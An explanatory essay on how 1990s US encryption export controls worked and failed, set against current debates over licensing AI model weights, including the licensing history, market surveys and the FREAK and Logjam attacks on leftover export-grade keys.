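# The 1990s encryption export controls as a precedent for controlling AI model weights

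## How the United States controlled encryption exports, and what model weights are

For most of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed an export licence, which a government agency granted or refused case by case. Foreign competition, the export of source code in printed books, and the lawsuit *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* undermined the controls, and the Clinton administration lifted most of them in January 2000. Supporters and opponents of government controls on exporting AI model weights now both cite the episode. Model weights are the files of numbers that make a trained model work.

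An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to foreigners, without government permission. It does not restrict domestic use, and Americans could always use encryption of any strength inside the country. But the export limits still affected what companies sold at home, because most did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress, the Clinton administration used export controls partly for this indirect effect.

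### Encryption, keys and key length

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros (bits), can read it. The procedure is often public, in which case secrecy depends on keeping the key secret. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the most advanced methods were classified until the 1970s and served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, dominated the field. As computer networks spread, banks, companies and eventually online shoppers needed encryption too.

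*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to the combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another until the door opens. Cryptographers call trying keys in this way a brute-force attack. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the time needed to try them all.

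An attacker who can test a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values of a 40-bit key. The 16 extra bits in a 56-bit key multiply the work by 65,536, so the search takes about 2.3 years. A 128-bit key takes about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which halves each figure. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a real machine, described below.

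| Key length | Possible keys | All keys at 1 billion a second | All keys at 92 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years | about 10^20 years |

Ordinary computers of the time could not test a billion keys a second, but finding a 40-bit key took much less speed than that. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in January 1996, in eight days, on a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a programmable chip on a $400 card would need five hours on average, and concluded that 40-bit keys gave "virtually no protection". The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own cipher for unclassified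 data, used a 56-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 92 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*.

Strong encryption means encryption whose keys are too long to find by trying them all with current computers, so the required length increases as computers improve. In 1996 Blaze and colleagues put the minimum at 75 bits, or 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They also noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Companies that shipped 40-bit products abroad therefore saved almost no computing, and used the short keys to satisfy the licensing rules.

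### Source code, object code and what counted as an export

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Another program, usually a compiler, translates it into object code, which machines run and people rarely read. The National Research Council reported that when licensing officials moved a software product to the more lenient of the two control lists, they usually left the source code on the stricter list and moved only the object code, because users could not easily modify it.

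Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide for open-source developers, gave the practical reason for restricting source code more tightly than compiled programs. Permission to export usually depended on a limited key length, and anyone with the source code could lengthen the key and recompile the program. As a result, at the end of 1999 people abroad could freely download the 56-bit versions of the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers, but a developer effectively had no legal way to send encryption source code electronically from the United States to any country except Canada.

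The State Department's arms regulations, in a copy kept by the privacy group EPIC, defined "export" to include disclosing technical data to a foreign person, "whether in the United States or abroad". The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that a cryptographer who described new work at an American conference attended by foreigners could therefore, in principle, face penalties for exporting without a licence.

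The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the rule that moved most of the system to the Commerce Department, treated posting encryption code online as an export if people abroad could reach it. The person posting could avoid this if the site checked that every computer requesting the code was in the United States and warned the recipient about the export rules, and the recipient acknowledged them.

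The same rule kept encryption software under control even after someone had published it, meaning made it available to the public without restriction. US export law does not control most other software once it is published. The rule exempted source code printed in a book but covered the same text on a diskette. The Bureau reserved the option, however, of controlling printed code that a scanner could read. The people behind PGP, a program for encrypting email, used the exemption to send its source code abroad as books.

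The distinction rested on the legal theory that a program is closer to a device than to a text. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, the executive order that authorised the new arrangement, President Clinton (1996) declared that encryption software needed controlling for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey. The plaintiff in *Bernstein* challenged this theory.

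### The licensing system and how it changed

Until late 1996, nearly all encryption was on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms and military equipment. An exporter registered with the government and applied to the Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. The NSA advised on how the sale would affect national security, based on the product's sensitivity and who would use it. The Department could take as long as it needed and refuse on very general grounds. Controlling a domestic product is less useful when a comparable one exists abroad, which is known as foreign availability, but the Department could ignore this too.

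The Commerce Department ran a second list for dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Officials had 120 days to decide on an export application, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether comparable goods were available abroad. The National Research Council thought the most important difference between the lists was that the government reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once, which made it far simpler to sell overseas. Companies therefore tried to get their products moved to that list.

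Software usually qualified for easier export by using a 40-bit key. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, mass-market programs qualified if they used the commercial cipher RC2 or RC4 with 40-bit keys and met some further technical conditions. To check a program, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key, and the program passed if it returned the correct encrypted text. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and guessed that it was a political compromise.

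Companies could export stronger products for certain users. Software built only for banking transactions could have keys of any length. The munitions list also excluded programs that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering, without hiding any content. The State Department generally licensed encryption stronger than 40 bits, often 56-bit DES, for internal use by banks and American-controlled firms abroad.

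After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council identified two purposes for the export controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to foreign messages whatever they did. The other was to watch and influence the industry, because a company that wanted to export had to show the government what it was making. Delay is a more modest aim than prevention, so whether the controls worked depends a good deal on which of those aims they are judged against.

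From 1996 the Clinton administration also tried to use the controls as a bargaining tool. It wanted companies to build in key recovery, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain with legal permission. The changes of the next few years begin with that bargain and end without it:

- **November and December 1996.** Clinton moved all encryption except items designed for military use from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length. Exporters could sell 56-bit products without it for two years if they committed themselves to developing or marketing recoverable ones, and the Bureau checked their progress every six months. The move did not bring the usual leniency of the Commerce list. Clinton's order switched off the duty to consider foreign availability and gave the Justice Department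 a vote on licences.
- **1998.** The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, which companies could now export after a single review to all but embargoed countries and those it accused of supporting terrorism. It allowed stronger encryption for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, for insurers and health organisations and, with some restrictions, for online merchants.
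- **September 1999.** The administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government users after a technical review, except in seven countries: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It also said that foreigners working for American firms in the United States would no longer need a licence to work on encryption.
- **January 2000.** The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the new policy into force and widened it. Retail products could go to governments as well. A developer could post publicly available source code on the internet without any review, after telling the Bureau the web address or sending it a copy.

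Companies still had to submit many products for review, report certain sales, and get a licence to sell non-retail encryption to a foreign government. Exports to the seven countries remained banned. But ordinary commercial software, and code that its developers gave away, no longer needed a licence.

### Model weights and open-weight releases

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called model weights, and adds up the results. It repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. In a toy model with two inputs and weights of 0.8 and −0.3, the computer would multiply the first input by 0.8 and the second by −0.3, then add the two products. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

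Training sets these values automatically, starting from random numbers. The training program gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The developer then saves the weights as a set of files.

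The weights are therefore separate from both the code that trains a model and the code that runs it. The training code yields a capable model only for someone who also has the data and the computing power. The code that runs a model carries out the multiplications. It is comparatively short, developers have published many versions of it, and without the weights it produces gibberish. Most of what the developer paid for ends up in the weights, and whoever copies the files gets it without paying for the training. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard disk. Running a model of that size takes several expensive chips, a tiny fraction of what training it requires.

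Weights do not fit neatly into the old distinction between source code and object code. Like object code, they are used by machines and people cannot usefully read them, but they are not compiled from a human-readable original. They are also much easier to alter. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, to change what it does, including which requests it refuses. Officials in the 1990s were willing to release object code because users could not easily modify it, and that reason does not apply to weights.

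A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. It can then refuse some requests, keep records and close accounts. Or it can release an open-weight model by posting the weights for anyone to download and run. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because developers often withhold the training data and training code. After the release, the model runs on machines the developer does not control, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the definition that the Commerce Department applied to encryption code in 1996, posting the files on an open website would have been an export.

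Encryption software and model weights are both files, and a copy of either works as well as the original. The failed attempt to license encryption software may therefore help show whether licensing would work for model weights.

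## Three views of what the precedent shows

People who cite the encryption controls in the debate over model weights draw three lessons from them. Some say that the controls failed and that controls on weights would fail for the same reasons. Others think weights differ so much from encryption software that the episode has little to teach. Still others conclude that a government can control a technology before publication but not afterwards. Much of the recent writing responds to a June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its newest models.

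### The controls failed and would fail again

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented the plaintiff in *Bernstein*, remembers the 1990s as a victory. *Privacy's Defenders Podcast* (Richman, 2026) gives the organisation's account, in which the government treated encryption "like a weapon" until a graduate student, a junior lawyer and a young digital-rights group sued and freed it from government control.

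In June 2026 EFF applied that lesson to AI. By its account, the courts of the 1990s recognised that software conveys ideas and technical know-how as well as performing a function, and that the government had overreached when it tried to stop private developers from sharing improvements in computer security. EFF grants that AI models raise new questions, but argues that restricting access to them raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did, because activists and ordinary users need good software to communicate freely. It also considers export controls unusually easy to abuse, and could not tell whether the June order was a misguided security measure or an attempt to punish Anthropic. It still accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules, provided they are rational and apply evenly.

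*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, makes a more practical argument for the same conclusion. It says the encryption controls failed because cryptographic knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software while industry pressed for change, and it calls the parallel with advanced AI "close". It adds that the experts who know how to build these systems can move to the countries with the best pay and the most powerful computing facilities, which no control on files would prevent.

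*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on goods that officials can trace but much less well on anything people can copy as a file, and that in this respect open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". For its history, the paper relies on *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, a study of the encryption disputes by the think tank New America. New America also judged the government's domestic plan, key escrow, a failure. Key escrow resembled key recovery, and the objections over privacy, security and cost continued to outweigh any benefit.

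Foreign competition is the other practical argument. *Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) describes how Weeraman ordered a copy of the operating system OpenBSD from Sri Lanka about 25 years ago. It came with a T-shirt with the complete source code of OpenBSD's version of the Blowfish cipher printed on the back. The code came from Germany. If someone had written it in the United States, Weeraman notes, American law would have classed it as a weapon. Strong encryption was already available abroad, so in Weeraman's view the controls restricted only American sellers and their foreign customers. The old rules also treated showing source code to a foreigner as an export. Weeraman sees the same doctrine in the June order, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

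The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, says the order was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The R Street Institute, a think tank, turns this into a general test for policymakers in *Model Panic*: does restricting one provider control a capability, or only determine who can use it easily and who has to find another way? In July 2026 an article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, called it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

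*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) sets out the economics behind this view in the most detail, though it does not discuss the 1990s. Stout thinks export controls are most likely to work on physical technology that officials can find and isolate. A quantum computer, for instance, needs special refrigerators and heavy shielding, which are bulky and traceable. Weights, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy, and people around the world already have them. An embargo on open-weight models would also not cut off any income, because their developers give them away.

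Even controls on physical goods can encourage substitutes. Stout cites a study by the economist Ernest Liu and three colleagues, which examined a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout concludes that export controls at best gain time, and that their value depends on how the United States uses it.

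Holders of this view also point to the harm to people who lose access to good tools. Matthew Eitel reported in 2024, in the online journal of the policy institute CEPA, that the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, uses the encryption controls as a cautionary tale for any export control on open-source technology, including AI. Eitel quotes an assessment that the 1990s controls created "a double standard that left innocent Internet users abroad less secure" and hurt American competitiveness, with little evidence that they were achieving their goals.

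Stout expects controls on AI to do similar damage to defenders. Billions of devices need protection against phishing and intrusion, but few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a leading commercial model. Open models running locally may be the only affordable alternative. An August 2026 article in Just Security, another online journal of law and policy, warns of diplomatic harm. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build an advanced model from scratch, so they will adapt open ones. If American developers stopped releasing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress would probably not slow.

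Large companies have taken a similar position on policy. According to a September 2026 article in Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models.

### Weights are a different kind of thing

The case against the comparison has a practical half and a legal half, and different people make them.

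In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger makes the practical argument that most attempts to restrict a technology fail because too many people can produce it. Encryption spread everywhere because it is mathematical and costs nothing to copy. A programmer abroad who had read a published description of a cipher could write a working version on an ordinary computer.

Someone who has read the published research on AI is in a much weaker position. The transformer, the basic design of modern language models, is public, and so are the training techniques, but the reader lacks the computing power to turn them into an advanced model. That requires physical chips, which are made in specialised factories and run in data centres with large power supplies. Few organisations can produce such models, and even fewer sources supply the essential inputs. Gretzinger therefore sees a chokepoint (a stage or supplier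 that few can bypass) in AI development that encryption lacked.

The cost of training also gives developers a reason to guard the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole a developer's weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. Cryptographers, by contrast, often published their ciphers.

*When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of information-security professionals, argues that enforcement also differs. The encryption debates, it says, were often about whether a company could export a technology at all. Customers of a cloud AI service never receive the model, so the question becomes whether they have access, which the provider can withdraw completely. A foreigner who had obtained a copy of PGP in the 1990s could keep using it whatever officials in Washington decided later.

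In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the slogan "code is speech" claims far more than the judges in *Bernstein* did. He reads the case as showing only that something can be code and still be speech. The appeals court protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine and even experts cannot read them. He also points out that the court withdrew its opinion before the case settled, so the opinion has no legal force, although other judges have often cited it. He adds that the slogan has played a key part in how Silicon Valley sees itself.

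Rozenshtein extended the argument to model outputs in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article written with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They give the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle. Everyone at OpenAI might disagree, and so might the user, so it is hard to see the answer as a message from one person to another. Rozenshtein claims that the precedent does not give developers a general right to distribute weights, though he generally thinks the government should encourage open models. He and his coauthors do not claim that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech never limits laws on AI.

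A reader can accept either half of the argument without the other. If both are right, a government that restricted weights would not face the main obstacles of the 1990s, because few foreigners could make an equivalent product and a developer who went to court could not rely on the reasoning that helped Bernstein.

### Control can work before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right chokepoints. In the 1990s, officials tried to restrict code that anyone could copy once it was public. They also reviewed commercial products before release, which involved a limited number of firms that needed their permission. On this view, the product reviews could be a precedent for controlling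 model weights, while the attempt to restrict public code is a warning against trying to control weights after publication.

The argument depends on the fact that a release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this makes it harder to limit the damage if a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that, for the same reason, a developer's efforts to reduce risk before release matter more.

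Supporters of early action would intervene at different stages. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise argues that controls on copied files fail, and that governments should therefore concentrate on hardware, which inspectors can find and verify. It also recommends safety tests before release and institutional oversight.

Just Security's 2025 article *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* focuses on the decision to release a model. It argues that foreign users could get around export controls on open models by obtaining the files through theft or intermediaries, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. It proposes that developers assess each model's risks, taking into account what people can already do with existing models, with oversight from an independent body. Vetted researchers might get full access to a model that could help design a biological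 weapon, while less risky models would stay open to everyone. Permission would depend on the model, whereas in the 1990s it often depended on the buyer and the destination.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have duties to reduce risk. Even Stout, who wants to abandon export controls on AI, favours one chokepoint, the interface through which customers send requests to a company's model. The company can see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries there long before a regulator could.

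However, control before publication creates a legal difficulty, because a rule that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections so that it does not depend on how courts answer that question. The State Department's open-ended reviews of encryption exports fell far short of those protections.

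Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, make a similar recommendation but start from a more confident position. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still advise regulators to design licensing with the Constitution in mind. They suggest as templates the American systems for certifying aircraft designs, approving medicines in stages and preventing nuclear accidents.

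### The points in dispute

The three views conflict on six points, some of them factual and some legal.

1. **Whether the old controls failed.** *Sovereign by necessity?* treats their collapse by 2000 as proof of failure. But officials told the National Research Council that they hoped only to delay the spread of strong encryption, and Stout accepts that export controls can sometimes buy time.

2. **Whether weights can escape as the PGP books did.** The blogger Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a post of the same name, dismissed Rozenshtein's article as "poppycock" and predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. The size of a large model makes paper a poor way to carry it, but theft is another matter. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems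 in AI security.

3. **Whether foreigners can supply substitutes.** Weeraman and Cody hold that they could in the 1990s and in 2026 respectively. Gretzinger's argument implies that only developers with enough advanced chips can do so.

4. **Whether weights are speech.** Rozenshtein says that they generally are not. Another article in Lawfare describes language models as "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression, and would give them the strongest constitutional protection.

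5. **Whether control before publication works.** Khawam believes it can at the right chokepoint. R Street's question applies here too, because a restriction on one company may achieve little if users can get the same capability from another.

6. **Whether the spread of capable models helps or harms people.** EFF and Stout emphasise the defenders who need good tools. *AI Security Priorities* warns that someone who obtains a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and distribute the altered version widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests measuring a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

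## Whether the encryption controls failed

A government that restricts encryption exports may want to keep strong encryption from determined users abroad, slow its spread into everyday software, or continue reading foreign messages. The American controls did not stop determined users, but they kept the encryption in most everyday software weak for several years because American companies made most of that software and designed it to fit the export limits. How much the controls helped surveillance is harder to judge because the evidence that would settle the question is classified.

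### Determined users abroad

Two surveys counted encryption products made by companies outside the United States. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, kept a list from April 1993 to December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated that list for George Washington University.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
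| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

Hoffman and colleagues looked for new products by posting requests on mailing lists and newsgroups that cryptographers read, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web, which produced most of the additions. They searched for three weeks and thought a longer search would have turned up many more.

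At least 167 of the 805 products used a cipher with keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. The most common was Triple DES, which appeared in at least 123 products and applies DES three times with two or three different keys. The others were IDEA, Blowfish, CAST-128 and RC5. Many of the remaining products still relied on DES, which a $250,000 machine could by then break in days.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of companies and other groups that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP. The researchers listed the products by name, so a sceptic could check the count. A bigger weakness is that they counted products rather than users, so a program with ten customers counted as much as one with ten million. Some of the growth may also reflect better searching, since five of the additions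 came from Seguridata, a Mexican company that had existed since 1996.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, credit the 1999 researchers with showing that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. The 1999 count can't establish that, because nobody knows how many foreign products would have existed without the controls, or how many American products foreigners would have bought. But a determined user needed only one good product, and by 1999 there were well over a hundred to choose from.

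Foreign companies could make these products without American help because cryptographers usually published their ciphers in full, so that others could look for weaknesses. A programmer could write a version from the description, then check it by encrypting published test messages and comparing the output with the published results. The controls covered the finished program but could not remove the published mathematics from foreign libraries.

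American agencies had no authority over foreign companies that wrote their own versions of foreign ciphers such as IDEA. Swiss researchers developed IDEA, which has a 128-bit key, and described it in papers in 1990 and 1991. By 1999 at least 54 foreign products used it.

Netscape had published the specification of SSL, the protocol browsers use to encrypt their traffic with websites, and in 1995 the Australian programmer Eric Young began writing SSLeay, a free library that implemented it. Programmers anywhere could add strong encryption to their own software using source code written in Australia rather than the United States. Other developers took over the code in 1998 and renamed it OpenSSL, which became one of the most widely used encryption libraries on the internet.

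The German firm Brokat, which started in 1994, built a business on the American limits. Banks wanted customers to manage their accounts through a browser, but the export versions of Netscape and Internet Explorer were limited to 40-bit keys. Brokat sold the banks software that sent a small Java program to the customer's browser. The program did its own 128-bit encryption, using IDEA or Triple DES, so the browser's weak encryption no longer mattered. A 1998 report by an advisory committee to the US government, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, put Brokat's share of the European internet-banking market at 50%. Brokat won customers with strong encryption and then sold them other software. Encryption itself brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

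Some American companies also moved encryption work abroad. C2Net, a maker of web-server software, set up a development team outside the country, according to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). PGP's source code left the country in printed books. RSA Security hired foreign programmers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it. Foreign cryptographers could do original work too. When the US government invited proposals for a successor to DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and in October 2000 it chose a Belgian one.

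Officials replied that many foreign products were poor. The NSA tested 28 of them for a study with the Commerce Department and found that some were less secure than advertised, according to the press release in FAS's *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average, based on samples that Network Associates had bought or downloaded over the years, but they published no test results. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998), a Cato Institute paper, also disputed the official view. A careless buyer could end up with a bad product, but a foreign government or a well-organised criminal group was less likely to, because it could look for one that used a well-studied cipher such as Triple DES.

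### Everyday software

A study that the Commerce Department and the NSA finished in July 1995 and published in January 1996 gives a very different picture of the market. Reinsch (1996), the Commerce official responsible for export controls, explained it to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Staff at 31 American embassies reported on local demand and the American share of sales. The NSA bought and examined 28 foreign programs. The Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to about 200 software companies, but only 36 answered.

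American companies made the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, and had few viable foreign competitors. The vast majority of these programs used keys of 40 bits or less, so companies could export them without asking permission. American companies faced more competition in specialised security products, which British, German and Israeli firms also sold, and local suppliers often won much of their home market.

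The study and the surveys are compatible because they measured different things. Hoffman and colleagues showed that strong foreign products existed, while Reinsch's figures concern what most people bought. A determined user could look for something stronger than the default, but most people did not choose software for its encryption. They wanted a spreadsheet or a browser and used whatever encryption came with it, which was usually American and weak.

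The study had its own weaknesses. The NSA was assessing the effects of rules it had largely shaped, and the study dates from 1995, before much shopping or banking had moved online. Altman and McGlone report another criticism in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*. Foreign newcomers would struggle to win customers while American companies were known to sell adequate encryption, but if the controls stopped the Americans from meeting demand, rivals could establish themselves and become hard to dislodge. A survey of market shares in 1995 would not have shown this risk, because the Americans still had their lead. Brokat's rise over the next three years is the kind of result the critics expected.

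Companies filed 1,753 applications for encryption export licenses in the 1998 fiscal year, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, an official review from 1999. The Bureau approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, returned 165 without a decision and refused 13, worth about $2 million. The following year it refused 20 of 1,749, according to its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Because the Bureau refused only about 1% of applications, the controls must have had most of their effect earlier, when companies chose a short key to avoid the process or decided not to apply.

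The Bureau concluded in both years that the controls achieved their purpose, but it defined that purpose as restricting exports that would harm American interests, so every refusal counted as a success. The weakness of ordinary software is better evidence that the controls worked. From the 1992 agreement on 40-bit keys until the relaxation at the end of 1998, American mass-market programs generally had either weak encryption or a licensing problem. Officials had told the National Research Council that they hoped for delay, and the controls delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by several years.

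The delay hurt ordinary users and American companies. Foreign customers came to distrust American security products, and competitors encouraged this distrust. The Estonian firm Cybernetica advertised long keys and "no backdoors", and the British firm JCP called American export versions "crippled". In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned an official body that American encryption was too weak for reliable use, and that body said it might require the country's banks to buy Indian security software. The push for key recovery made the distrust worse, because some buyers heard that every American product gave the US government a way in.

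Estimates of the money lost are much weaker. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted in 1998 that the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute included indirect effects throughout the economy and assumed the policy would continue, which it did not. Reinsch's department could not produce a figure of its own, and he complained that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify the damage.

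### Surveillance

Export limits must have made much foreign traffic easier to read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine could have tried every 40-bit key in seconds, and the NSA had far more money. No public record shows how much of this traffic the agency collected, or how often it learned something that stronger encryption would have hidden.

The administration publicly defended the controls with general claims. Officials told Congress that the NSA had stopped criminals and terrorists by intercepting messages in time, and that strong encryption would have made this much harder. Opponents answered that such people could already get strong encryption elsewhere. Supporters of the controls conceded this but argued that even a drug cartel with its own software must eventually deal with banks and airlines. If those companies used key recovery, investigators could read at least the cartel's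 communications with them.

This fallback depended on companies adopting key recovery, and few did so willingly. In the spring of 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the administration's policy was right but its implementation had failed. Key recovery did not win broad support from other governments either. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed guidelines saying that members "may" allow official access to encrypted data, but did not require them to. Canada, Finland, Germany, France and Taiwan later relaxed or dropped their own key-recovery rules.

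### The weak keys that outlived the controls

One harm from the controls appeared only in 2015, fifteen years after the government had lifted most of the limits. When Netscape designed SSL, American websites had to serve both American browsers with strong encryption and foreign browsers limited to weak encryption. The browser therefore sent a list of the cipher combinations it supported, and the server picked one. Some of these were weak, "export-grade" combinations. Nobody needed them after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them.

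In March 2015, researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these leftovers. It targets RSA, a system in which a server publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them. The published key contains a very large number, the product of two primes. Anyone who can factor it into those primes can calculate the secret key. Since factoring is much quicker than trying every possible key, RSA keys must be far longer than those of a cipher such as DES. The export rules capped RSA keys at 512 bits.

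*Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes the steps of the attack. The attacker must be between the browser and the website on the network, for example by controlling a wireless hotspot.

1. The browser contacts the website and asks for ordinary, strong RSA.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export-grade RSA.
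3. The server, which still supports the old option, replies with a 512-bit key and signs it.
4. The browser ought to reject a key it did not ask for. Because of a bug, it accepts.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and so obtains the server's secret export key.
6. The browser encrypts a secret value with the weak key and sends it. Both sides will derive the keys for the rest of the session from this value, and the attacker can now decrypt it.
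7. The attacker reads everything that follows and can insert false data.

The researchers factored each such number in about 7.5 hours, on rented computers that cost $104. A browser would not wait that long for a page, but the attacker could do the work in advance. Creating RSA keys takes computation, so by default the popular Apache web server made one export key at startup and reused it until the next restart. An attacker could request that key, factor it overnight and then attack every vulnerable visitor until the server restarted.

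On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of the roughly 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trust accepted export-grade RSA. These sites, about five million in all, included those of the NSA and the White House and the FBI's page for tips from the public. Companies that deliver web pages for others, such as Akamai, ran most of the five million and quickly began disabling export-grade RSA. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the internet daily from the University of Michigan, found that the share had fallen to 6.5% about a week later. Among secure servers at the million most popular web addresses, it had fallen only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

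These figures measure how many servers were at risk, not how many people were harmed. An attack also required a browser with the bug, as many had, including Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android phones. OpenSSL had the bug too, although it descended from a library that an Australian had written outside the reach of American law. Its developers had followed a protocol that an American company had designed to comply with the controls.

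Logjam, which researchers disclosed later in 2015, worked without a bug in the browser. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret over an open line. The two computers share a prime number *p* and another number *g*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g^a* by *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each can then calculate *g^(ab)* mod *p*, which becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper would have to work out *a* or *b* from one of the transmitted numbers, which is impractical if *p* is long enough. Export-grade versions limited *p* to 512 bits.

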